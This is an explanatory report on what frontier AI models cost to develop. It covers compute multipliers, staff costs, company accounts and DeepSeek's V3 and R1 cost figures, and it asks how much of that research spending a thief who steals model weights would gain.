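Kyutai discarded 1,472 runs, or 42% of the total, because of bugs, wrong settings or poor results. These runs used only 10% of the computing, since the team cancelled most of them quickly and only four used more than one GPU-year (one chip running for a year). Debugging used another 3.9%. Together, failures and debugging used more than three times as much computing as the final runs. The Allen Institute groups failed runs with its other development work, so its papers don't show how its failures compare.

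The Allen Institute used another model to generate part of the text for Olmo 3's post-training. This took 4.9 million chip-hours on Frontier, a US government supercomputer. Morrison and colleagues report these hours separately because Frontier's chips are slower than those used for the rest of the project, but electricity use allows a rough comparison. Generating the text used about 2 gigawatt-hours, slightly more than all the final runs combined, and including it raises the electricity multiplier from 5.3 to 6.3. The company totals above already include this kind of computing.

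Purchased data is the hardest cost to estimate. López-Rauhut and colleagues and Cottier and colleagues both leave it out. Payments to publishers, and to people who write or grade example answers, should appear in a company's research and development expense, but combined with other costs.

### Staff

Cottier and colleagues estimated staff costs from the lists of contributors in each model's paper. GPT-3 had 25 contributors, GPT-4 had 284 and Gemini Ultra had 941. For most models, they assumed that each person spent between 5% and 80% of a full-time job on the project, with a median of 20%. They multiplied the resulting number of full-time staff by the annual cost per person and the length of the project. Using salary data from two websites, they put the annual cost per person, including taxes, benefits and share awards, at $210,000 to $690,000, with a median of $330,000. At the two medians,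 GPT-4's contributors would have cost about $19 million for each year of the project.

Staff made up 29% to 49% of the development cost of the four models with share awards included, and 19% to 33% without them. Including the awards makes sense for a valuation, because an owner that pays staff in shares is still giving up something valuable. But they are hard to price, especially for OpenAI in its early years, when the value of its equity was uncertain.

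The 49% staff share for Gemini Ultra is probably too high. Google's in-house chips cost it less than Nvidia's would have, which raises the staff share. The Gemini paper also lists 428 people under the general heading "Contributors". Cottier and colleagues assumed that each gave only about 1% of their time, but even that may be too much. Between GPT-3 and GPT-4, the staff share changed little while hardware costs for all of development rose from $4 million to $90 million, so OpenAI's staff costs seem to have risen about as fast as its hardware costs. Cottier and colleagues warn against extending this pattern to later models.

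Dividing the computing multiplier by the non-staff share of total cost gives a multiplier that includes staff. With computing at 2.2 times the cost of the final run, the total is 3.1 times the final run if staff account for 29% of it, and 4.3 times if they account for 49%. Applying the same staff shares to Olmo 3's multiplier of 5.6 would give a total of about 8 to 11 times the final run. This is only a rough guide, because staff costs may not grow in proportion to experiments.

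### Company accounts

Company accounts combine staff, data and computing in one figure. OpenAI is still private, but some of its accounts have become public. TechSpot reports that its research and development expense was $7.81 billion in 2024 and $19.18 billion in 2025, and that $10.59 billion of the 2025 figure went to Microsoft, which supplies much of its computing. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Loss Rose Eightfold in 2025 as Costs Hit $34 Billion* (2026) reports that an independent journalist shared the 2025 figures with the Financial Times, and that unnamed people familiar with the matter confirmed them. OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock-market listing in June 2026, so audited figures may follow.

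The 2024 expense allows a rough check on the staff estimates. If $5 billion of the $7.81 billion went to computing, then 36% went to staff, data and everything else. If the accounts included only the $4 billion of computing that OpenAI charged to that year, the figure is 49%. Both are close to what Cottier and colleagues found for staff alone using a different method. Dividing the full $7.81 billion by the $480 million spent on final runs gives a multiplier of about 16.

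Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 computing about equally between research and serving customers. Epoch also says that the roughly $50 billion OpenAI has committed to computing in 2026 is about three times its 2025 budget, which implies that research computing cost around $8 billion in 2025. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft suggest a figure nearer $10.6 billion. On either figure, research computing was only about half of OpenAI's research and development expense.

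Nobody has published an estimate of what OpenAI spent on final runs in 2025, but a low multiplier looks implausible. A multiplier of 4 would mean the company spent $4.8 billion on final runs, enough for about twelve on the scale of GPT-4.5. Yet GPT-5, its main release that year, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5.

R&D World, a trade publication, puts Anthropic's research and development spending at $9.74 billion for the first half of 2026, about the same rate as OpenAI's in 2025.

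None of these totals gives the cost of one model. A year's expense includes work on future models and omits earlier research that the stolen model relied on. OpenAI's research and development expense more than doubled between 2024 and 2025, so the spending on future models probably outweighs the missing earlier research. The multiplier for any single OpenAI model from that period is therefore probably below 16.

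## What did DeepSeek-V3's reported $5.6 million cover?

DeepSeek is a Chinese AI developer that the hedge fund High-Flyer spun off in May 2023. In December 2024 it released DeepSeek-V3, a language model that came close to the best American models on many tests. Anyone can download the weights, so nobody needs to steal them, but V3 is a useful test case because DeepSeek published the chip-hours of the final training run, which few developers of models that good have done. The $5.6 million is what it would have cost to rent the chips for that run, and it excludes everything DeepSeek spent working out how to do the run.

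### The calculation

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) divides the run into three stages and calculates the cost of each, assuming that an H800 chip rents for $2 per hour.

| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Context extension | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

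Each trillion tokens of pre-training took 180,000 chip-hours, or 3.7 days on DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 chips, and the whole stage took about 54 days. Context extension is further training that lets the model handle longer documents, in this case up to 128,000 tokens. Post-training took only 5,000 chip-hours, which the full cluster could have done in about two and a half hours.

The $2 hourly rate is an assumption and may not match what DeepSeek paid. At the $1.50 to $3.00 that Denain and Wu allow for Chinese developers, the same hours cost $4.2 million to $8.4 million. DatacenterDynamics' *Anthropic CEO downplays DeepSeek models, calls for more chip sanctions* calls the rental figure imprecise because DeepSeek did not rent the servers. If so, the amortised cost is the better measure. If each chip, with its share of servers and networking, cost $61,000 new and was a year and a half old when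 the run began, the run would have used up about $3.8 million of the hardware's value. Electricity would bring the total to a little over $4 million. This estimate uses an H100's list price, and DeepSeek may have paid more or less for its H800s.

Buying the 2,048 chips with their servers and networking would have cost about $105 million to $125 million, roughly 20 times the reported figure.

### Do the chip-hours add up?

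Outsiders cannot audit DeepSeek's chip-hours, but they can check whether the number is reasonable for a model of this size. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many sub-networks and sends each token through only a few of them. It therefore uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token. Applying the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token to those 37 billion gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pre-training. Finishing in 2.664 million chip-hours would have required the chips to average about 35% of their peak speed in the common 16-bit number format. That is at the top of the range that Denain and Wu assumed for Chinese developers, but it is believable because DeepSeek did part of the arithmetic in a faster 8-bit format.

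*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (Press, 2025) makes a similar check with a more detailed formula. Press, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, used the dimensions of V3's network to estimate that training took 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations, or about 2.5 million GPU-hours. He put the cost at $2.9 million, about half of DeepSeek's figure, mainly because he assumed that a GPU costs $10,000 a year, or about $1.14 an hour. He notes that operating costs could add 50% to 100%. That would raise his price to between $1.70 and $2.30 an hour, close to DeepSeek's $2.

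Press calls the agreement "remarkably good", but it is less precise than it appears. He counts a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, whereas chipmakers count them as two, and he uses a round number for chip speed. The check can probably rule out a fivefold error in DeepSeek's hours, but it can't confirm them to within 10%.

It also relies on information from DeepSeek. Anyone who downloads V3 can confirm its size, but not how much text DeepSeek trained it on. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, raised this point while accepting the $6 million at face value. If DeepSeek had used twice as much text, the true cost would be about twice as high. The 14.8 trillion tokens are close to the 13.4 trillion suggested by a well-known rule that a model should train on about 20 tokens per parameter. There is no particular reason to doubt the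 figure, and the dispute that followed was mostly about what it left out.

### What DeepSeek left out

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states, immediately after the $5.6 million total, that this figure excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data".

The same document describes some of that excluded work. DeepSeek ran ablations on its method for spreading tokens evenly among the sub-networks, on a technique for training the model to predict several tokens at once, and on 8-bit arithmetic. It had also tested V3's two main design features in an earlier model, DeepSeek-V2. One of them, multi-head latent attention, reduces the memory a model needs while running. It took a whole team several months to develop, according to *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025).

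DeepSeek never had to go back to an earlier saved version of the model during the final run, so the $5.6 million includes almost nothing for failed training. When a run this large goes smoothly, the developer has usually already found most of the problems in de-risking runs.

The 5,000 hours of post-training also leave out the work of training a teacher model. Part of that stage was distillation from one of DeepSeek's R1 reasoning models, which must have taken chip time to train, and the table does not include that time. Nor do the hours cover any versions of post-training that DeepSeek tried and discarded. There can be many of these. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, writes in Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* that his team trained about 1,000 versions while developing the post-training for a model called Tülu 3, only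 one of which would appear in a table like DeepSeek's.

### How people read the figure in January 2025

V3 drew modest attention outside the field until DeepSeek released the reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025. Investors then sold technology shares, and Nvidia's share price fell by about 17%. Many commentators treated the $5.6 million as the price of catching up with the leading American companies. An early academic paper, *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), put the figure at one-fiftieth of the cost of comparable models. Others claimed that DeepSeek had done for $6 million what had cost American companies billions.

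If V3 cost one-fiftieth as much as comparable models, those models would cost about $280 million each. The closest model with published chip-hours is Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, a somewhat weaker model from July 2024 whose weights are also free to download. Its training took 30.8 million GPU-hours, which at $2 an hour is about $62 million, or 11 times V3's cost. This is still a very large gap, and both figures are for final training runs. The claim about billions compares DeepSeek's final run with other companies' total spending, including their research, staff and data centres.

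The broader reading persists in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026), which argues that DeepSeek proved the high costs of training "were not technically necessary" and that careful engineering eliminated them. V3 showed that a run of under 3 million chip-hours could produce a model of that quality in late 2024, which many people would have doubted. But DeepSeek's figure leaves out the cost of finding out which run to do, so that has to be estimated.

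### What the critics said

Lambert published his response in early January, before the fall in share prices. He thought the pre-training experiments probably used two to four times as much compute as DeepSeek reported for the final run, because developers commonly test ideas in many small runs, typically on models of 1 to 7 billion parameters. He said a team with 139 technical authors could easily cost more than $10 million a year. He estimated the cost of a year of DeepSeek's operations at around $500 million, and said it could exceed $1 billion in the United States.

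Lambert had no inside information about DeepSeek and said he did not know whether it owned or rented its chips. His employer also builds models and publishes their weights, so DeepSeek is both a competitor and a source of useful techniques. He has argued, including in his post, that developers should also release their data and code. He later added a note saying that DeepSeek had plainly stated the exclusions and that he mainly objected to how the public had used the number.

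On 31 January, Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centres, called the $6 million headline wrong. They compared it to treating the cost of one part in a product's bill of materials as the cost of the whole product. They estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips. That generation includes the H100, the H800 and the H20, a version for the Chinese market that is less suited to training. They put DeepSeek's total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at $944 million. They were confident that it had spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history.

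SemiAnalysis sells its detailed estimates to subscribers, so it benefits from appearing better informed than the news coverage. The free article gives the totals but not the calculations behind them. The public breakdown lists about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, plus orders for many more H20s, so it's unclear how many of the 50,000 chips DeepSeek had while developing V3.

Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that V3 was "on-trend at best". He said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model he considered better than V3, had cost "a few $10M's" to train 9 to 12 months earlier. He guessed that the cost of a given capability falls about fourfold a year, so he expected a model as good as Sonnet to cost a third or a quarter as much by the time of V3. He also judged V3 to be worse than Sonnet by the equivalent of a twofold difference in training cost, so he considered one-eighth of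 Sonnet's cost normal for V3. Eight times V3's reported cost is $45 million, which fits his description of Sonnet's cost.

The conclusion depends heavily on the fourfold guess. Amodei mentions that his team estimated in 2020 that training methods were improving 1.68-fold a year. At that rate, the expected saving after a year would be about 3.4-fold, including the factor of two for quality, and V3 would have been well ahead of the trend. He argues that progress has sped up since then, which is plausible. The factor of two is his own judgement of a competitor's product.

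Amodei also pointed out that all the large developers, including DeepSeek, own many more chips than they use for their best-known models. The rest go to research, and sometimes to larger models that are not ready for release. He valued DeepSeek's reported 50,000 chips at about $1 billion and concluded that its total spending as a company was "not vastly different" from that of American laboratories.

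He had an interest in saying so, because DeepSeek competes with Anthropic and he wrote the essay to defend American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. Those restrictions would have looked pointless if DeepSeek had succeeded with very few chips. Only Anthropic can verify what Sonnet cost, and he declined to give an exact figure. He also said he could not be certain of DeepSeek's chip count. His essay cites SemiAnalysis for the mix of chips, so it does not independently confirm SemiAnalysis's account.

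The chip count also changed as people repeated it. Lambert cites an estimate of 50,000 A100 equivalents, which he attributes to Patel, and a lower estimate of 20,000. Amodei had told interviewers that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s, and he corrected this in the essay. The A100 is an older chip with about a third of an H100's peak speed, so if the 50,000 meant A100 equivalents, DeepSeek would have had about a third of the computing power of 50,000 H100s.

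Lambert notes that Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, under pressure from export controls, have good reason to advertise how much they can do with less. A company that held restricted chips would also have reason not to say how many it had. Amodei thought that any H100s DeepSeek had must have been smuggled, though Nvidia said that DeepSeek's work complied fully with the rules.

### Why $1.6 billion isn't V3's cost either

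The $5.6 million leaves out most of what DeepSeek spent, as critics said. But the $1.6 billion that some people used instead overstates V3's cost by far more than the $5.6 million understates it, because servers last for several years and are used for many models. Patel and colleagues themselves say that DeepSeek shared its chips with High-Flyer, and that the two used them for trading and serving users as well as for training and research.

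A fleet of 50,000 chips running all year would provide 438 million chip-hours. V3's final run used 2.788 million, or about 0.6%, which the whole fleet could in principle have completed in a little over two days. Most of the other 99.4% must have gone to other work or gone unused.

The $1.6 billion can be used to check DeepSeek's assumed rent. If the servers last four years and the $944 million covers operating them for all of that time, the total of about $2.5 billion, spread over 50,000 chips, comes to roughly $1.45 per chip-hour. With a three-year life it is about $1.94. Idle time would raise both figures, and treating an H20 as equal to an H800 distorts them somewhat. The SemiAnalysis estimate is therefore broadly consistent with DeepSeek's $2 per chip-hour and with a final run that cost about $5 million. SemiAnalysis priced all the servers over their lifetime, while DeepSeek priced only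 the chip time used in the final run.

Lambert's $500 million for a year of operations also covers the whole company, including the cost of running DeepSeek's chatbot, its other models and any unsuccessful research. Lambert estimates that the pre-training experiments cost two to four times as much as the final run, which comes to only $11 million to $22 million.

### A range for V3's development compute

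Nobody outside DeepSeek knows how much it spent on chip time to develop V3, but the multipliers and training shares from other developers give a rough range. The table applies each to the reported $5.576 million.

| Comparison | Total compute as a multiple of the final run | Implied cost for V3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cottier and colleagues, low end | 1.2 | $6.7 million |
| Cottier and colleagues, middle | 2.2 | $12 million |
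| Cottier and colleagues, high end | 4 | $22 million |
| MiniMax (training share 22.6%) | 4.4 | $25 million |
| Olmo 3 | 5.6 | $31 million |
| Z.ai (training share 12.3%) | 8.1 | $45 million |
| OpenAI (training share 9.6%) | 10.4 | $58 million |

These figures assume that DeepSeek reported its chip-hours accurately, that a chip-hour cost $2 for experiments as well as for the final run, and that DeepSeek divided its computing much as the developer in each row did. At $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, the full range would widen to $5–87 million.

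The lowest figures are hard to believe. A multiplier of 1.2 would leave just over $1 million for all the experiments behind a model with several new features, and for the R1 model that helped to train it. The estimates based on company-wide shares are probably too high, because DeepSeek was developing R1 at the same time and only part of that cost should count toward V3.

V3 also differs from Olmo 3 in that nearly all of its final run was pre-training. The Allen Institute's total for that stage was only 3.2 times its final runs, which would imply about $18 million for V3. But DeepSeek was the first to publish results from 8-bit training at this scale, which probably needed more testing than a familiar method would. A reasonable guess is around $30 million, and anything from $18 million to $45 million would be unsurprising.

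DeepSeek had enough chips for $58 million of computing even if SemiAnalysis overestimated its fleet. At $2 per chip-hour, $58 million buys 29 million chip-hours. That is under 7% of a year's hours on 50,000 chips, or about a third of a year's hours on the 10,000 H800s alone. On only the training cluster's 2,048 chips, the same work would have taken more than a year and a half.

Staff costs come on top. If each of the 139 technical authors spent a fifth of their time on V3, at Cottier and colleagues' middle estimate of $330,000 a year, staff would cost about $9 million a year, or $46 million if they all worked on it full time. Chinese salaries are generally lower than American ones, but Patel and colleagues report that DeepSeek allegedly offered promising candidates more than $1.3 million. They put its workforce at about 150, so most of the company seems to have contributed to V3 in some way.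 A total development cost of $40 million to $60 million seems plausible, including staff but not any purchases of data.

If someone had stolen V3 shortly before its release, a valuation based on DeepSeek's published table would have put the loss at a seventh to a tenth of what the model probably cost to develop. A valuation based on the $1.6 billion figure would have put it at about 30 times the development cost.

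### The R1 figure

When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it did not say what the model had cost to train. Patel and colleagues thought this was deliberate, because a figure would have shown that the company had more chips than people believed. Amodei guessed that making R1 from V3 had been "probably very cheap".

DeepSeek published a figure in September 2025 in the peer-reviewed *Nature* version of the R1 paper. An appendix to the updated *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) breaks it down, again at $2 per H800-hour.

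| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training R1-Zero, a precursor model | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating examples to train on | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Training R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

R1-Zero took about 198 hours on 512 chips, and R1 took about 80 hours on the same number. Taken at face value, these figures support Amodei's guess and count against the idea that DeepSeek was hiding a very large bill. However, they are DeepSeek's own figures and cover only the runs that led directly to the finished model.

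The $294,000 reported for R1 covers a second stage of training, which started from the pre-trained version of V3. The two final runs together cost about $5.9 million, and the R1 stage accounts for 5% of that. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* and The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* both explain this, and The Decoder's article adds that outside estimates of V3's cost ranged from tens to hundreds of millions of dollars.

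Other outlets repeated January's comparisons. CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* compared the figure with a 2023 remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that training foundational models had cost much more than $100 million. ITPro's *DeepSeek’s R1 model training costs pour cold water* said the figure appeared to have "completely shot down" Amodei's prediction that building a future model could cost more than $100 billion. ITPro did mention the $6 million for the base model, but the cost of fine-tuning one existing model is weak evidence of what a much larger one will cost in a few years.

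The R1 figure also leaves out preparatory work. DeepSeek first tried its methods on a model with 30 billion parameters, using older A100 chips, but did not report the chip-hours for those trials. The figure is based on chip-hours, so it excludes the work of people who checked some of the training examples by hand.

Together, the two tables show how easily costs can be left out when each model is counted separately. V3's post-training used a model from the R1 series as a teacher, and R1 was later built on V3. DeepSeek's figure for V3 excludes the teacher, and its figure for R1 excludes V3. Each calculation is reasonable for one run, but estimating the full cost of R1 requires adding the two figures and finding the cost of the earlier R1-series model.

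### DeepSeek-V4

DeepSeek put a cost table in the introduction to its V3 report. The introduction to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives model sizes and token counts but no chip-hours or dollar figure. V4-Pro, the larger of the V4 models released in 2026, has 1.6 trillion parameters, uses 49 billion of them for each token, and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. The smaller V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters, uses 13 billion for each token, and was trained on 32 trillion tokens.

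By the six-operations rule, those sizes mean that pre-training V4-Pro took roughly three times as much arithmetic as pre-training V3. If DeepSeek got the same speed out of each chip, that comes to about 7.9 million H800-hours, or $16 million at $2 an hour. V4-Flash would add about $4 million. The real cost could easily be half or double this, because DeepSeek may have used different chips and the rule does not account for V4's new way of processing long texts.

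Post-training is harder to estimate and probably matters more than it did for V3. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to imitate them all. A table like the one for V3 could reasonably include or exclude the specialists, and the choice might change the total considerably.

The staff has grown as well. TechNode's *DeepSeek V4 report shows multiple R&D staff departures* (2026) counts nearly 300 research and engineering authors on the V4 report, about twice the 139 on V3's. If each gave a fifth of their time at the same $330,000 a year, their time would cost about $20 million a year, as much as the estimated cost of pre-training both models.

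## How much of the research spending do stolen weights carry with them?

DeepSeek's final run for V3 cost about $5.6 million, and the computing behind the whole project probably cost around $30 million. A thief who copied the weights before release would have gained everything the final run produced. Most of the other $24 million paid for knowledge of how to train such a model. The thief could have recovered only part of that knowledge from the weights, and it is less clear how much.

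### The case for counting only the final run

Money spent on failed experiments is a sunk cost and adds nothing to the finished file. Suppose two developers produce identical models with identical $100 million final runs, but one first spent $50 million on experiments and the other spent $900 million because it made more wrong guesses. The two files would contain the same numbers, so a thief would have no reason to prefer the one that cost more to develop.

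Anyone who already knows the recipe has to repeat only the final training run, and there are many ways to learn the recipe. Denain and Wu mention publications, rumours, training on a leading model's outputs and studying how the model behaves. A follower may also benefit from knowing that something is possible, because it can stop paying for the alternatives. Brundage adds in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that people move between companies all the time and bring secrets with them. A rival laboratory that steals weights may therefore already know much of the recipe.

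This argument depends on the thief knowing the recipe, and there is little evidence on how much of it followers usually know. Denain and Wu looked for signs of this knowledge in the training shares of MiniMax and Z.ai, but call the evidence inconclusive.

### The case for counting the search

Without the search for a good design, nobody would have had the training recipe. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of how well the US government could respond to AI threats, quotes RAND's point that weights are the result of "many different costly and challenging prerequisites". A developer that chose the wrong design could have spent the same $100 million on a final run and got a poor model. A newcomer training its own model would face the same risk.

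The way to price that risk is expected cost, which is the average cost per success over many tries:

expected cost = cost of one attempt ÷ chance that it succeeds

If a run costs $100 million and succeeds 40% of the time, ten runs cost $1 billion and produce four good models on average, or $250 million per model. A single developer that keeps trying until it succeeds also spends $250 million on average, because it always pays for one run and has a 60% chance of paying for a second, a 36% chance of paying for a third, and so on. It has about a one-in-five chance of needing at least four runs and spending $400 million or more.

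A thief that would otherwise have attempted its own run avoids an expected $250 million, whether the owner succeeded at the first attempt and paid $100 million or failed four times first and paid $500 million. A newcomer could not count on a final run as smooth as DeepSeek's.

The $250 million is the expected cost if every failed run goes to the end and the developer learns nothing from failure. Both assumptions are too pessimistic. If the developer notices each failure after spending $30 million, the expected cost falls to $145 million. Early cancellation may well be common, since Kyutai stopped most of its failed runs quickly. If failed runs go to the end but the chance of success rises with each attempt, from 40% to 60%, 80% and then 100%, the expected cost is about $189 million.

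Knowing the recipe raises the chance of success. For a thief whose chance rises from 40% to 90%, the expected cost of the same run falls from $250 million to $111 million, close to the price of the run itself. The recipe is therefore worth about $139 million to that thief, plus the cost of the smaller experiments needed to find it. Which expected cost is the better figure depends on what the thief already knew.

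### Dividing research among several models

A developer's research usually helps it build several models. Accountants call such shared spending a joint cost, and there is no single correct way to divide it. Suppose a developer spends $900 million on research that leads to three successive models, whose final training runs cost $50 million, $100 million and $300 million. The table divides the $900 million first equally, then in proportion to the cost of each final run. All figures are in millions of dollars.

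| Model | Final run | Research, split equally | Total | Research, split by final-run cost | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 50 | 300 | 350 | 100 | 150 |
| Second | 100 | 300 | 400 | 200 | 300 |
| Third | 300 | 300 | 600 | 600 | 900 |
| All three | 450 | 900 | 1,350 | 900 | 1,350 |

If the first model is stolen, the developer can put its cost at $350 million or $150 million for the same spending, depending on the method. If the third is stolen, the figure is $600 million or $900 million. A developer that wanted a large figure for an insurance claim could choose whichever method gave the stolen model the higher cost.

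An equal split makes sense if all three models relied on the research to a similar extent. A proportional split may be better if the larger models needed more testing, but it assumes that research spending rises in proportion to the cost of the final run, and GPT-5 is a reason to doubt that. Multiplying the cost of a final run by a company-wide multiplier is equivalent to a proportional split. The company in the table spent three times as much in total as on final runs, so each total in the last column is three times the cost of the final run.

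Published estimates involve similar choices. When a company releases both a base model and a fine-tuned version of it, Denain and Wu count the base model's training only once. That is right for a company's total, but a thief who took only the fine-tuned version would still benefit from all the base model's training. Denain and Wu also leave out models that companies trained for particular customers and never released publicly, although the research spending presumably covers work on those too. They think this omission makes little difference.

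Neither column shows how much a newcomer would save by stealing the weights. Suppose that $600 million of the programme paid for research that all three models needed, and that each model also needed $100 million of its own research. A newcomer that wanted only the second model would have to spend $800 million on the common research, that model's own research and its final run. That is at least twice the amount assigned to that model under either split. The newcomer could then use the common research for later models, which matters when comparing it with a thief.

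### What a thief can learn from the file

Banerjee argues in the blog post *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a thief learns "the model architecture but not much else" from the weights, and so gains little for its own research. The post is short and, by Banerjee's account, hastily written, but its main claim fits what developers disclose. OpenAI's *gpt oss*, which describes a model that anyone can download, gives the number and size of the components in each layer but describes the training data only in broad terms, as a text-only dataset with trillions of tokens.

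Weights usually come as labelled tables of numbers. The dimensions show how many layers the model has and how wide they are. They do not always show exactly which operations connect the tables, so a thief without the code may have to work some of them out by trial and error. A reader who replied to Banerjee pointed out that this depends on the file format, since some formats store the model's structure along with the numbers.

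Training data is harder to recover, partly because of its size. The pre-training text for OLMo 2, an earlier Allen Institute model, came to 22.4 terabytes. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of the 13-billion-parameter version take up about 26 gigabytes, almost 900 times less, so they can hold only a small part of the text. Size is less of an obstacle for post-training data, which is often under a gigabyte.

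Two groups have shown that some post-training data can be recovered from a model. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) found that openly available models readily reproduce examples from post-training. Most were not word for word, so the usual checks for exact or nearly exact copies missed at least nine-tenths of them. A small model trained on the recovered examples came close to one trained on the original data on most tests, but did clearly worse on an instruction-following test. A thief with stolen weights would have the same control over the model as someone who had downloaded an open one.

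In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to find substitutes for a model's fine-tuning data. They compared the model's weights before and after fine-tuning, then searched a large collection of public text for passages that would move the original weights towards the fine-tuned ones. In sorting news stories into four topics, a model trained on the selected passages was right 80% of the time, compared with 65% for one trained on random passages and 88% for one trained on the real data. The method thus closed almost two-thirds of the gap between random passages and the real data on this task, and about 40% and 33% of the gap on two other sorting tasks.

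The method requires the weights from before fine-tuning and some knowledge of how the developer trained the model. A thief who copied only the finished version would not have the earlier weights. Morris and colleagues worked with models of at most 3 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well the method would work on a frontier model.

| What the developer knows | What a thief can get from the weights alone |
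| --- | --- |
| Size and layout of the model | Nearly all of it |
| Exact operations between the tables | Some of it, with trial and error |
| Post-training data | Possibly a useful approximation |
| Pre-training data | Fragments |
| Training recipe, such as the order of stages and the settings for each | Hints at most |
| Negative results | Almost nothing |

The last row may account for much of the research spending. Someone who copied the finished Tülu 3 would learn almost nothing about the roughly 1,000 versions Lambert's team tried before it, and might repeat many of the team's mistakes when training a successor.

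Banerjee allows for an exception. If a developer trained the model on its own internal documents, or let it keep learning while in use, a thief might be able to extract research secrets by prompting it. The same reader doubted that developers train on such secrets, or that prompting would reveal them. Neither offers evidence, so it would be unwise to value a theft on the assumption that the thief could extract these secrets from the model.

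### Why the recipe can be worth more than one model

RAND followed its 2024 study of model weights with *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which covers the techniques and design know-how used to build a model. According to the report, stolen weights give a thief an immediate capability, because the thief can run or fine-tune the model without doing any more research. Stolen insights give the thief what the report calls a "generative advantage", because they can be used to improve one model after another.

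They illustrate this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a post-training method in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. A thief who had learned the method before its publication could have made every language model it later trained much more useful, even though it would not have gained a model from the theft.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, an almost threefold reduction each year. By this rough measure, insights that put a thief a year ahead in method would let it do a $100 million training run for about $35 million. It would save a similar proportion on later runs until others found the same techniques, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say can take anything from weeks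 to years.

They did not try to price any particular theft. Their work draws on a workshop and interviews with about 20 experts, mainly about how insights leak and how to protect them. They describe an invented company where an employee pastes a training recipe into a chat channel, and say the recipe is worth hundreds of millions of dollars in computing. They give no calculation for the figure, but savings could easily reach it if a company trains large enough models. For example, a technique that halves the cost of a $300 million training run would save $300 million over two such runs.

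*Lock Down the Labs*, an essay in *Situational Awareness* by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, goes further. It argues that companies need to secure their algorithmic secrets years before they need to secure their weights to the same standard, and that the coming breakthroughs will matter more than a computing cluster 10 or 100 times larger. At a threefold improvement a year, a factor of 10 is about two years of ordinary progress and a factor of 100 is about four. The claim therefore holds only if the breakthroughs are much larger than average or the thief is years behind. Either is possible, but the historical rate does not show that a typical stolen technique is worth that much.

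Insights are also less certain to be useful. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a stolen recipe has little direct value to a thief without the chips, data and engineers to carry it out, although the thief could sell it to someone who has them.

### When the thief takes the code as well

Banerjee adds that an attacker able to steal the weights has probably stolen many of the algorithmic secrets too. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give some reasons to agree. A company can keep its weights on a few locked-down servers, but its insights are spread across code, documents, messages and employees' memories. They treat protecting insights as an addition to protecting weights. An intruder who has worked through a company's network to reach its best-guarded files may well have found the training code on the way.

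How much of the research a thief gets depends on where the theft happens. Companies also keep copies of the weights on the servers that answer customers' requests, and sometimes on a customer's own premises. A thief who breaks in there may find the software that runs the model, which would settle most questions about the architecture, but no training code or records of experiments. Even a thief who breaks into a research team's systems may get only part of the research, because Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe firms that let each team see only its own part of the recipe.

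Even a full copy of the code usually contains less about what the developer tried and dropped than about what it finally did. Internal documents may fill some of the gaps, but some of what staff know is not written down. The $600 million of common research in the example is therefore an upper limit on what a thief could get by copying files.

### Weights alone, and weights with the recipe

Suppose a newcomer in the example wants the second model now and a model like the third one later, and has the skill and chips to train it. It can build both, steal only the second model's weights, or steal them together with the code and recipes. The table shows what it would spend on each option, in millions of dollars, assuming no failed runs and no cheaper route to either model.

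| | Builds both | Steals the weights | Steals weights, code and recipes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Second model | 800 | 0 | 0 |
| Third model | 400 | 1,000 | 400 |
| Both | 1,200 | 1,000 | 400 |

With the weights alone, the thief avoids the whole $800 million cost of the second model, including the common research, but does not learn most of what that research taught the owner. To build the third model, it has to pay the $600 million for common research that it skipped before, plus $400 million for the third model's own research and final run. The theft mainly postpones the common research, so over the two models the thief saves only the $200 million for the second model's final run and the research specific to it.

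Postponing the research can still be valuable. The thief has a strong model in the meantime, and might cancel the next model or find that the research has become cheaper. The thief could also use the stolen model to speed up research. Banerjee considers this one of the better reasons to steal an unreleased model, and imagines a model that makes AI research five times faster. In that case the $1,000 million might fall substantially, though the saving would come from what the stolen model can do, not from what its owner spent.

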